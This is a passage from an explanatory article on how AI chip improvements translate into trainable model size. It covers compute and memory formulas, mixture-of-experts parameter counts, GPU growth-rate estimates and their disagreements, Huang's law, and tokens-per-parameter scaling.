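# How hardware improvements are projected to raise the size of AI models that can be trained

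## What sets the size of a model that can be trained

An AI model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine the model's output for a given input. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI introduced in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2026, has 2.8 trillion. Training is the long computation that sets the parameters, and the chips that run it limit how many a developer can afford. Forecasters use hardware to project the size of future models because chips have improved at a fairly steady rate and chipmakers announce products years ahead. They often state a trend as a doubling time, the time a steadily growing quantity takes to double.

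A chip's speed, its memory capacity and the rate at which data moves between its memory and processor each limit model size in a different way.

### Training and the chips that do it

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word, and predicts the next token from the ones before. Training repeats one step many times. In the forward pass, the computer runs a batch of text through the model to get predictions. In the backward pass, it works backwards through the model to calculate each parameter's gradient, which is how a small change in that parameter would affect the error. A procedure called the optimiser then shifts every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI typically used batches of about half a million tokens and repeated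 the step 250,000 times.

Training a model consists almost entirely of multiplying and adding decimal numbers in large tables, called matrices. Each multiplication or addition is one FLOP, and a chip's FLOP/s is the number it performs each second. A model's training compute is the total FLOP used to train it.

An ordinary processor has a few versatile cores, while a GPU (graphics processing unit) has thousands of simple ones that apply the same instruction to many numbers at once. *Scaling*, a University of Washington lecture (Farhadi and Pratt, 2026), gives this as the reason GPUs suit matrix arithmetic. An accelerator is any chip designed or adapted for AI arithmetic, such as a data-centre GPU or Google's TPU. A consumer GPU is a graphics card sold to the public, such as Nvidia's GeForce RTX cards. Most accelerators use HBM (high-bandwidth memory), which is stacked beside the processor,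 while consumer cards use GDDR, which is cheaper and slower. The amount of memory also differs. *VRAM Estimation*, a set of working notes, lists 24 GB for the RTX 4090 consumer card, 80 GB for the H100 accelerator and 180 GB for the newer B200. Makers also link accelerators closely within a server or rack to form a scale-up system, which works almost as one large chip.

How many parameters fit in a gigabyte depends on the number format. FP32 uses 32 bits, or 4 bytes, for each number. FP16 and BF16 use 2 bytes, FP8 uses 1, and FP4 uses half a byte. One bit records the sign, and the rest are divided between range (how large or small the number can get) and precision (how many digits it keeps). Shorter formats save memory and speed up arithmetic, but they lose precision. They also make FLOP/s figures easy to misread, because the difference between an old chip's FP16 speed and a new chip's FP4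 speed comes partly from the change in format.

### Total and active parameters

A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. Many of the largest open models of 2025 and 2026 are instead mixtures of experts. These models store many blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small component called the router picks a few of them for each token. A model's total parameters are all those it stores, and its active parameters are those it uses to process a given token.

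*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses Mixtral 8x7B, an early model of this type from the French company Mistral, as its example. Mixtral has 47 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for each token. Each layer has eight experts, and the router picks two of them. The six unused experts account for the difference of 34 billion, so each expert has about 5.7 billion parameters across all the layers, leaving fewer than 2 billion that every token uses. Computation per token depends on the 13 billion active parameters, but memory use depends on all 47 billion, since the router may pick any expert for the next token and, as *Tying the Loop* (2026) notes, the full set has to stay in memory.

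Developers have since widened the gap between total and active parameters. Mistral Large 3 has 675 billion total and 41 billion active parameters, according to Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025). Its successor, Mistral Large 4, raised the total by about half but the active count by only a fifth (Franzen, *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, 2026). Chinese developers have widened the gap further, judging by the figures in the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card and DeepSeek's V4 Pro model card.

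| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Total-to-active ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47 billion | 13 billion | 3.6 | *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 41 billion | 16 | Mistral AI |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 20 | Franzen |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 27 | Moonshot AI |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 31 | *Kimi K2* |
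| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 | DeepSeek |

Some authors call the ratio in the fourth column "sparsity", though chip makers use that word for hardware that skips zeros in a matrix. Because of this ratio, two forecasts that make the same assumptions about future chips will differ by a factor of twenty or thirty if one projects total parameters and the other projects active parameters.

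### Two formulas

Training compute is about six times the active parameters times the training tokens:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of active parameters and D the number of tokens. The six is the number of operations each parameter requires per token. In the forward pass, the chip multiplies the parameter by an input value and adds the product to a running sum, which takes two operations. The backward pass multiplies and adds twice, once to compute the parameter's gradient and once to carry the error back to the previous layer, which takes four more.

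Kaplan and colleagues used this estimate for dense models and left out the computation attention uses to compare each token with the others in its passage. The omission hardly matters for short passages. According to *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, in How To Scale Your Model, these comparisons take as much computation as everything else only when the passage's length in tokens is eight times the model's width. For a model whose layers are about 8,000 numbers wide, that is about 64,000 tokens.

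Using total parameters instead of active ones causes a much larger error. The Kimi Team trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the model's 32 billion active parameters, but 9.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 31 times as much, with its trillion total parameters. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) use total parameters in the formula, but only for dense models, where the two counts are equal.

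The Commission's worked examples also show that training compute is only loosely related to model size. A model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. A model about a sixth of that size, with 600 million parameters, took over one and a half times as much compute (1.3 × 10²³ FLOP) because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

For memory the usual estimate is 16 bytes per parameter, and here the total count is the right one:

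M ≈ 16 bytes × total parameters

*ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues at Microsoft, 2019) gives this account. It applies to training with Adam, a widely used optimiser, in ordinary mixed precision, meaning that the chip does most of its arithmetic in a 16-bit format. Each parameter, or weight, takes 2 bytes of memory and its gradient another 2. The optimiser needs 12 more bytes per parameter, 4 each for an FP32 copy of the parameter, a running average of its gradients and a running average of their squares. GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters therefore occupy only 3 GB in 16-bit format, but training them needs at least 24 GB.

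*Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the same sum, but it is only a convention. The Kimi Team, for example, trained Kimi K2 with a different optimiser, MuonClip, and developers have several other ways to reduce the load or spread it over many chips.

Training also needs memory for activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the chip keeps for the backward pass. This memory grows with the batch size. For GPT-2 with a batch of 32 passages of about a thousand tokens each, Rajbhandari and colleagues put it at 60 GB, more than twice the memory for everything else. Recalculating most of the activations during the backward pass reduces this to about 8 GB but requires extra computation.

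A dense model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens needs 6 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹⁰) = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP of training compute and 16 GB of memory before activations. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) includes a real model of almost this size, with 998 million parameters and 20 billion tokens, and a mixture of experts with the same active size but 8.5 billion total parameters. The formula gives both models the same training compute, but the memory requirement rises from 16 GB to 136 GB, which is more than an H100 holds.

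### Four meanings of "the largest trainable model"

Sometimes a model counts as trainable if it simply fits in memory, so memory capacity limits its size. Rajbhandari and colleagues calculated the memory needed for a trillion parameters when the largest language models had fewer than twenty billion. At 16 bytes per parameter, the model would need 16 TB, or 16 GB per GPU if spread evenly over 1,024 GPUs. That is half the capacity of a 32 GB GPU of the time. The model would fit, but they warned that training it could take more than a year.

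For most developers, a trainable model is one they can finish training in acceptable time and at acceptable cost, which depends on FLOP/s. The research group EleutherAI gives the relation as training compute = FLOP/s achieved × seconds. Utilisation, the share of peak FLOP/s that a real run achieves, is well below 100 per cent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another.

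Farhadi and Pratt put the compute needed to train Meta's Llama, with 65.2 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, at 5.48 × 10²³ FLOP. At an assumed 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for each Nvidia A100 accelerator, this would take about 380,000 chip-hours and cost $1.5 million at $4 an hour. The actual run took 1.02 million chip-hours and cost about $4 million, so each chip averaged roughly 1.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The European Commission gets the same rate by assuming that an A100 has a peak of 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and runs at 50 per cent utilisation. At that rate, one A100 would finish the 1-billion-parameter example in a little over nine days.

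When money is the limit, the most relevant figure is price-performance, the FLOP/s that a dollar of hardware buys. The ratio of total to active parameters also matters. Franzen reports that Mistral trained Large 4 in roughly two months on 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell GPUs. At equal utilisation, a dense model with a trillion parameters would have processed about a twentieth as much text on the same machines in that time.

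A model that fits in memory and finishes training on schedule can still be a poor use of compute. By the 6ND formula, training 30 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes the same compute as training 60 billion on half a trillion, but there is no reason to expect the two models to be equally good. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) defines the compute-optimal size as the parameter count that, with its matching number of tokens, gives the lowest error for a fixed amount of training compute. This size depends on FLOP/s and the supply of data.

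The amount of training data greatly affects how long a trillion-parameter model would take to train. Rajbhandari and colleagues measured about 38 trillion FLOP/s per GPU on a model a tenth of that size. At that speed, 1,024 GPUs would need a year and a half to train a dense trillion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens, roughly what OpenAI used for GPT-3. The same GPUs would need nearly a century to train it on twenty tokens per parameter, close to the ratio that DeepMind's Chinchilla study recommended in 2022.

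Developers also have to run the model for users, so they have little reason to train one that is too slow or too expensive to use. In *Scaling AI*, an analysis for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2023) estimated that running costs grow with about the square root of training costs, so a model that costs a hundred times more to train costs ten times more to run. Lohn concluded that companies were probably building smaller models than their training budgets allowed. This pressure is still visible in the table above, where active parameter counts have grown much more slowly than total counts.

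Serving a model is limited by memory capacity and by memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves from memory to the processor. Capacity is the easier limit to meet, because a finished model needs no gradients or optimiser copies. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 to run in a 4-bit format, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. At half a byte each, its 2.8 trillion parameters take about 1.4 TB, compared with about 45 TB for training under the 16-byte rule. The parameters alone nearly fill the memory of eight B200s, and every conversation needs more memory for its stored context. *How To Scale Your Model* puts this at 8 GB for 8,000 tokens in a moderately sized model, though developers often use designs that need less.

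Memory bandwidth limits how fast a model can generate text. To produce one token, the chips have to read every active parameter from memory, which for Kimi K3 means about 52 GB. A system that delivered 5 TB a second could give a single user at most 96 tokens a second, however fast its arithmetic. Serving many users at once lets them share each read, but this helps less in a mixture of experts, where different users' tokens go to different experts. Slow generation also slows training that includes reinforcement learning, as Kimi K2's did, because the model has to produce attempts at tasks before the optimiser can adjust the parameters according to how well those attempts turn out.

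## Measuring how fast training hardware improves

Chips have become faster and gained memory through most of the past two decades, but published estimates of how fast they improve differ by a factor of two. Growth of 36 per cent a year multiplies a chip's speed by 4.7 over five years, while growth of 69 per cent multiplies it by nearly 14. Both estimates are for 16-bit arithmetic on AI hardware, and they differ mainly because the researchers counted different things.

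### Fitting a growth rate

To measure a trend, researchers list chips with their release dates and specifications and fit an exponential curve:

Y = α × e^(βt)

The exponential curve is Y = αe^(βt), where Y is the specification, such as FLOP/s, t is the date in years, α sets the starting level and β sets the steepness. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line, ln Y = ln α + βt, and ordinary linear regression finds its slope, β. Annual growth is then e^β − 1, and the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ β. For example, a slope of 0.523 means growth of 68.7 per cent a year and a doubling about every 1.3 years.

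*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found this rate for the FP16 speed of Nvidia's best data-centre GPU of each year. Speed rose about 6,400-fold, from 0.35 trillion FLOP/s for the first GPU in the series, the Tesla C870 of 2007, to 2,250 trillion for the last, the B300 of 2025.

Comparing only those two chips would give 63 per cent a year, somewhat below the fitted rate. For memory, the same method gives a rate above the fitted one, since going from 1.5 GB to 270 GB in 18 years is growth of 33 per cent a year, against a fitted 29.8 per cent. Comparisons over short periods are even more misleading. Nvidia's best GPUs of 2020 and 2022 both had 80 GB, so memory seemed to have stopped growing, but it then grew by 50 per cent a year between 2022 and 2025.

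### Nvidia's data-centre GPUs from 2007 to 2025

The MIT team collected specifications for 102 GPUs and fitted each trend twice, once to all of them and once to a subset of 18. The subset contains the best performer of each year among the GPUs with a known launch price. The team ranked performance by the average of peak speeds in FP16, FP32 and FP64, a 64-bit format for scientific work.

| Measure | Best GPU of each year: growth a year | Doubling time | All 102 GPUs: growth a year | Doubling time |
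|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed | 68.7% | 1.32 years | 62.3% | 1.43 years |
| Memory size | 29.8% | 2.66 years | 23.4% | 3.29 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 29.6% | 2.68 years | 22.6% | 3.41 years |
| Launch price | 22.7% | 3.39 years | 14.8% | 5.03 years |
| Power | 8.6% | 8.45 years | 4.6% | 15 years |
| FP16 speed per dollar | about 37.5% | 2.2 years | 40.8% | 2.0 years |
| Memory size per dollar | 5.8% | 12 years | 9.0% | 8 years |

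The best GPUs improved faster than the whole range in speed and memory but more slowly per dollar, because each year's best chip has also become bigger and more expensive. The C870 drew 171 watts, and the B300 draws 1,100. Launch prices in the study run from $1,300 to $55,000. Since 2024 Nvidia has built its top GPUs from more than one die, or piece of silicon, and the study counts each package as one GPU. Some of the 68.7 per cent therefore comes from putting more silicon into each unit.

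The prices are the weakest part of the data. Nvidia seldom publishes prices for its top accelerators, and large customers negotiate their own, so Del Sozzo and colleagues left about a third of the GPUs out of the per-dollar trends. They also didn't adjust prices for inflation, which makes progress per dollar look slower than it was. For the best GPUs, the fitted line accounts for 98 per cent of the variation in (logged) FP16 speed but only 42 per cent of the variation in memory per dollar. The 5.8 per cent figure is therefore rough, although memory per dollar clearly grew far more slowly than speed per dollar.

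Within the chip, speed has also grown faster than memory. At the fitted rates, the best GPU's FP16 speed grows nearly 190-fold in a decade, while its memory size and bandwidth grow only 13- or 14-fold. FP16 speed per unit of bandwidth grew 30.2 per cent a year. A processor that outgrows its memory spends more of its time waiting for data, a problem engineers call the memory wall.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Nvidia adopted in 2016, kept the gap from growing even wider. The first model with HBM had a bandwidth of 732 GB a second, more than twice that of the best model in the preceding GDDR generation, but only half the memory capacity. Memory size has since grown 31.8 per cent a year among data-centre GPUs with HBM, compared with about 18 per cent among those with GDDR.

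The memory gap has not widened steadily. From the H100 in 2022 to the B300 in 2025, FP16 speed and memory bandwidth both rose by a factor of about 2.3, while memory capacity more than tripled. Nvidia put much of its effort in those years into shorter number formats such as FP4, in which the B300 reaches 14,000 trillion FLOP/s.

Leaving out other makers probably matters little for the frontier. AMD's best accelerator had a fifth of the FP16 speed of Nvidia's best in 2017 but was 12 per cent faster in 2025, and the two companies' chips have had similar memory sizes and bandwidths. All these speeds are theoretical peaks, which assume a clock rate that the chip can hold only briefly. If utilisation changes over the years, real training speed will follow a different trend from peak speed.

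### Why Epoch AI's rates are lower

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, has also published several estimates, most of them lower. Its *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) covered 47 accelerators that AI researchers commonly used. Their FP32 speed without special matrix hardware doubled every 2.3 years, which is growth of about 35 per cent a year. Memory capacity and bandwidth each doubled about every four years, or grew by 19 per cent a year. In Epoch AI's later data, 16-bit speed grew by 36 per cent a year, compared with Del Sozzo and colleagues' figure of 62 per cent for all 102 GPUs.

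Part of the gap comes from the choice of chips. Epoch AI's current database has more than 180 accelerators, including Google's TPUs, Chinese designs and some GeForce consumer cards. A chip that hardly anyone bought affects the trend as much as the H100, which Del Sozzo and colleagues object to. But a narrower set can also mislead. In an Epoch AI study of 470 GPUs from 2006 to 2021, price-performance doubled every 2.46 years overall and every 2.07 years among the 26 GPUs known to have trained notable models. The difference was within statistical error, and Epoch suspected that some of it arose because laboratories had moved to better cards over time, which would make the trend look steeper even if the hardware improved no faster.

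Most of the gap seems to come from tensor cores, units that multiply small matrices in one operation. Nvidia introduced them in 2017 with the V100. The first version multiplied two 4-by-4 matrices of FP16 numbers and added a third, performing 64 multiply-and-add operations per clock cycle. In Epoch's data, the V100's ordinary cores run FP16 at 3.1 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, 1.5 times the speed of the previous year's P100, and its tensor cores run at 1.2 × 10¹⁴, almost six times the P100's speed. Epoch puts tensor-core speeds in a separate series, while Del Sozzo and colleagues switch to the tensor-core figure as soon as there is one, so their trend includes the whole jump.

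They argue that the two kinds of core compete for the same space on the chip, so designers can trade one for the other, and the B300 has very few FP64 units for this reason. For anyone training a model, theirs is also the more realistic measure, since training runs on tensor cores. (Epoch's separation is incomplete in any case. For the B200 and AMD's MI300X, the same speed appears in both 16-bit series.)

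Projecting the joined trend forward is harder to justify, because designers can add tensor cores only once. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that FP16 hardware and tensor cores together raised performance roughly tenfold. Without that gain, growth from the C870 to the B300 falls from 63 to 43 per cent a year. Growth is similar between two chips that both have tensor cores, the V100 of 2017 and the B300 of 2025. In Epoch's data, performance rose 21-fold between them, or 45 per cent a year. Both 43 and 45 per cent are safer starting points for a forecast than 68.7 per cent.

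The measured rate of improvement also depends on whether it includes gains from shorter number formats. Epoch's 2023 study held the format fixed and reported those gains separately. On the same chip, FP16 arithmetic on tensor cores was on average about eight times as fast as FP32 arithmetic on ordinary cores, and on the H100 it was about fifteen times as fast. An eightfold gain is three doublings, which would take seven years at the fixed-format rate.

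Del Sozzo and colleagues also calculate separate trends for different number formats, but the trends still mix some formats. Nvidia's GPUs had no FP16 hardware before 2016, so the FP16 trend uses their FP32 speeds for those years. From 2020 on, the FP32 trend uses speeds for TF32, a tensor-core format with only 19 bits.

Epoch AI's figures are higher when it reports overall progress. Its *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, estimates that AI performance per chip has grown by a factor of about 1.6 a year since 2015, very close to Del Sozzo and colleagues' 62 per cent.

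### What a dollar buys

*Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gave Epoch AI's best-known estimate of price-performance growth, a doubling every 2.6 years. To price each GPU, Epoch AI divided the inflation-adjusted price of a whole eight-GPU server by eight, because a GPU is of little use without the networking and other parts around it. Epoch AI's November 2026 overview still gives a doubling time of about 2.5 years since the early 2010s.

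An example in the same overview shows how easily the choice of number format can change the answer. Nvidia's H100 cost six times as much in 2022 as the P100 did in 2016 but, according to Epoch AI, performs 17 times as much computation per dollar. That implies that computation per dollar doubled every year and a half. It also implies that the H100 is about 100 times as fast as the P100, which matches the H100's 8-bit speed, but in FP16 it is only about 50 times as fast. With both chips in FP16, the gain per dollar is eight- or ninefold, and the doubling time is close to two years.

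Epoch AI's newest estimate is higher, at 49 per cent a year between 2023 and 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36 to 66 per cent. It differs from the older one in two ways. Epoch weights each chip by sales, dividing the computing power of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by the total that buyers spent on them. It also multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number it processes, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't count as an improvement.

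This correction works less well for the newest chips. Halving the number of bits normally doubles the speed, but the B300 runs FP4 about 3.1 times as fast as FP8. A rating based on its FP4 speed is therefore around 55 per cent higher than one based on its FP8 speed.

Growth of 49 per cent a year does not mean that progress has permanently sped up. Price-performance rose only 6 per cent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. When a three-year period includes one large jump, the growth rate depends heavily on the start and end dates. Price-performance also varies by buyer. Google's TPU v6e offers almost six times as much computation per dollar as an H100 because Epoch prices it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while H100 buyers also pay Nvidia's margin.

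Some developers run short of electricity before money, so the relevant rate for them is the improvement in energy efficiency. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports a rate that doubles efficiency about every two years. For the best Nvidia GPUs, Del Sozzo and colleagues found that efficiency in FP16 rose 55.4 per cent a year, a figure that again includes the arrival of tensor cores.

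Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown by a factor of five a year since 2020, far above any estimate of hardware progress. The rest of the growth comes from developers using more chips and running them for longer, both of which depend on budgets.

### Huang's law

The fastest published rates are known as Huang's law, a set of claims named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang originally described a 25-fold improvement every five years, which is a doubling every 1.1 years. The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on* reports that the journalist Christopher Mims, writing in the Wall Street Journal in 2020, described the law as performance more than doubling every two years. Nvidia's *Heeding Huang's Law* reports a 1,000-fold improvement over a decade in a single GPU's performance at running AI models. By 2024 Huang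 was presenting a 1,000-fold gain in eight years. In 2026, Jon Peddie Research reported, Huang spoke of a 40-million-fold gain in ten years, but that was for a rack-scale system, so the figure reflects both better chips and more of them working together.

The eight-year claim is based on a rise from the P100's 19 trillion FLOP/s in FP16 to the B200's 20,000 trillion in FP4 with sparsity, a hardware feature that skips zeros. That is a gain of about 1,000-fold, or 138 per cent a year. Sparsity accounts for a factor of two, but only for data with zeros in the right pattern, and going from 16 bits to 4 accounts for another factor of about four. Without these two factors, the gain is about 130-fold, which still includes the one-off gain from the introduction of tensor cores.

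Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, gave a similar breakdown of the ten-year claim in his 2023 Hot Chips keynote, *Hardware for Deep Learning*. He attributed a factor of about 16 to number formats, 12.5 to complex instructions (the kind that tensor cores carry out) and 2.5 to better manufacturing. Together these give a factor of about 500, which sparsity doubles to about 1,000. Manufacturing, the traditional source of progress in chips, thus contributed less than 10 per cent a year.

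Gains from shorter number formats will run out soon. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs halved the format three times between 2016 and 2024, from 32 bits to 4. Only two more halvings are possible, to 2 bits and then 1, and neither looks practical for general training because a 2-bit number can take at most four values, compared with 16 for a 4-bit number. Training also tends to need more precision than running a finished model, so developers may not be able to use even today's shortest formats throughout training. According to Epoch's current overview, there is little or no room for further shrinking. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that bit widths will keep falling, and so reject Huang's law as a basis for forecasts.

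### How long the trend can last

Manufacturing gains have a limit too, since a transistor cannot be smaller than an atom. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* estimates when this limit will matter. It fits a model to 1,948 GPUs released from 2006 to 2021 and finds that transistor size and the number of cores explain almost all the progress in speed. It then extends both trends until each reaches a limit. Transistors stop shrinking at a size between about 3 and 0.7 nanometres, where the lower figure is roughly the size of one silicon atom. After that, designers can still add cores by using fewer transistors for each, until the cores become too simple to perform well.

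The team ran this projection 1,000 times with different assumptions about the limits. The median date for reaching the first limit was 2030, and for the second it was 2033. Progress was projected to stop between 2027 and 2035, and by then the top GPUs would reach 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in FP32 without tensor cores.

Some chips are already inside that range. Epoch's hardware data list AMD's MI300X of 2023 at 1.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and its successor a year later had the same speed. Nvidia's chips are just below the range, and their plain FP32 speed has changed little, from 6.7 × 10¹³ for the H100 in 2022 to 6.2 × 10¹³ for the B200 and 8 × 10¹³ for the Blackwell Ultra of 2025. Over the same three years, the FP16 speed of Nvidia's tensor cores rose 2.5-fold, so the nearly flat FP32 speeds do not show that the transistor limit has arrived early. Plain FP32 speed has become a poor guide to training speed,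 and the model was not meant to cover tensor cores.

The model's dates are more useful than its ceiling. The top of its range is 12.5 times the Blackwell Ultra's level, which hardware would reach in about 2034 if it doubled every 2.3 years. If the model is roughly right, a forecast that extends today's trend to 2031 includes years when the trend should start to slow.

The main reason to doubt the dates is that the model leaves out chips with stacked layers of transistors. One analysis cited by Epoch AI estimated that transistor density could still improve 20- to 100-fold, depending on whether such stacking succeeds. In other respects the model may be too optimistic, because it assumes that transistors will keep shrinking at their past pace until they reach the limit and that AI software can use ever more cores.

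Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines assumed that price-performance would double about every 2.5 years and level off after improving about a millionfold from its 2020 level. That is 20 doublings, so the plateau would come around 2070. Epoch's ceiling is much lower, at about 5 to 50 times the FP32 speed of Nvidia's A100 from 2020. The two forecasts do not directly contradict each other, because Cotra was estimating the price of computation and counted specialised designs and cheaper production as well as smaller transistors. But most of the millionfold gain would have to come from sources other than smaller transistors, and two that have contributed a lot so far, tensor cores and shorter number formats, can add little more.

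Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the rates they measured will continue, because many of the gains came from short-term measures such as lower precision and multiple dies. They also expect the current shortage of memory chips to widen the gap between computation and memory.

### Which rate to use

For projecting training compute, growth of 30 to 45 per cent a year is easier to defend than a higher rate. Memory needs a separate rate. The second row of the table, calculated from the V100 and the B300, excludes the one-off gain from tensor cores.

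| Measure | Growth a year | Doubling time | Question it suits | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed, best Nvidia GPU, 2007–2025 | 69% | 1.3 years | How fast did the best single chip improve, from all causes? | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| FP16 speed, tensor cores throughout, 2017–2025 | 45% | 1.9 years | How fast might the next chips be in the same format? | Calculated from Epoch AI |
| FP32 speed without tensor cores | 35% | 2.3 years | How close are chips to the transistor limits? | Epoch AI |
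| Price-performance, leading chips | 30% | 2.6 years | How much more training will a fixed budget buy over a decade? | Rahman |
| Price-performance, all AI chips sold, 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years | How much more did buyers get for their money recently? | Epoch AI |
| Energy efficiency | 40% | 2 years | How much more training will a fixed power supply allow? | Epoch AI |
| Memory size, best Nvidia GPU | 30% | 2.7 years | How large a model fits on a fixed number of chips? | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
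| Memory size per dollar, best Nvidia GPU | 6% | 12 years | How large a model fits on the chips a fixed budget buys? | Del Sozzo and colleagues |

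## From more computation to more parameters

Doubling the computation a developer can afford does not double the size of the model. A bigger model also needs more text to learn from, and the compute has to cover both. If training tokens rise in proportion to active parameters, so that D = rN, the formula C ≈ 6ND becomes C ≈ 6rN², which gives

N ≈ √(C ÷ 6r)

The variable r is the number of tokens per active parameter. If r stays constant, 100 times the compute gives 10 times the active parameters and 10 times the text, and parameters take twice as long to double as compute does. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla model used 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP and 20 tokens per parameter. Putting those figures into the formula gives 70 billion parameters, the model's actual size.

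A moderate error in r has a limited effect, since doubling r makes the model only 29 per cent smaller. But r has changed by far more than a factor of two over the past six years.

### Tokens per parameter

Kaplan and colleagues expected parameters to grow much faster than training text. In their 2020 fit, the best model size grew with the 0.73 power of compute, so 100 times the compute meant a model 29 times larger but only 3.5 times the text. Developers accordingly built large models and trained them on relatively little text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

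The Chinchilla study reversed this in 2022. DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much text, and Chinchilla performed better. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* later attributed most of the disagreement to Kaplan's team leaving some parameters out of its count and fitting its curve to small models.

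Twenty tokens per parameter became the standard figure, but the best ratio depends on the text and the training recipe. When Meta repeated the analysis for Llama 3 in 2024, it estimated that the best model for its compute budget would have 402 billion parameters and train on 16.55 trillion tokens, a ratio of 41. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports a best ratio of only 10 to 12, with no clear change as compute grew. A forecaster who borrows a ratio from another developer's model could easily be off by a factor of two.

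Mixtures of experts need more text per active parameter than dense models do. Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, fitted a curve to more than 280 training runs. For a budget of 10²⁰ FLOP, their best dense model had 5.7 tokens per parameter, while their best model with 32 experts had 37 per active parameter. At 10²² FLOP, which is beyond the models they trained, the gap narrows, with 4.7 for the dense model and 11 for the model with 32 experts. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) also finds that tokens per active parameter rise with the number of experts at every budget, but it draws on the same fitted results, so it adds little independent support.

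Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide better support in *Towards Greater Leverage*, which reports their own experiments at Ant Group. At 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the top of their range, their formulas imply that the best mixture-of-experts model uses 37 per cent less computation per token than the best dense model and is trained on 60 per cent more text. Relative to its active size, it is therefore trained on about 2.6 times as many tokens as the dense model.

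These studies also test the rule that model size grows with the square root of compute, which predicts a tenfold increase in size for 100 times the compute. For that increase in compute, Tian and colleagues get 10.4 times the active size for mixtures of experts and 12 times for dense models. Ludziejewski and colleagues get 11 times for dense models but 18 times with 32 experts. In Meta's fit, the best ratio of training tokens to parameters rises by half for every thousandfold increase in compute, which gives a bit under 9 times. Tenfold is a fair central value, but the effect of an error in the exponent grows with the length of the forecast.

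What developers actually do varies more than the fits, as Epoch AI's data on open models show.

| Model | Year | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 20 | 20 |
| BLOOM-176B | 2022 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2023 | 29 | 29 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | 286 | 286 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | 214 | 214 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 39 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 22 | 400 |
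| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 15.5 | 484 |

DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 have nearly the same ratio of training tokens to total parameters as Chinchilla. This may not be a coincidence. In the experiments of *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025), mixtures of experts reasoned best at about 20 tokens per total parameter, but did better on tasks that depend on memorised facts with more parameters and fewer tokens.

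The square-root rule gives active parameters, which a forecaster multiplies by the total-to-active ratio to get total parameters. Researchers have not agreed on the best ratio. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) puts the ideal active share at 40 per cent for a model with 30 billion total parameters and 22 per cent for one with 671 billion. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion, activates under 6 per cent. The paper explains such models with a second, lower optimum that factors in efficiency.

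Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, found no ideal ratio of total to active parameters. With training compute fixed, their models kept improving as the ratio rose to about 67, the highest in their data. On four servers of Nvidia B200s running for five days, however, models with a ratio above about 25 used the chips too inefficiently to complete the training that the fit called for. If later hardware runs such models more efficiently, total parameters could grow faster than the square root of compute.

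### Why developers choose smaller models

As Lohn argued, the cost of running a model pushes developers towards smaller ones. Ludziejewski and colleagues add that cost to the training budget, at the two operations per active parameter that a forward pass takes:

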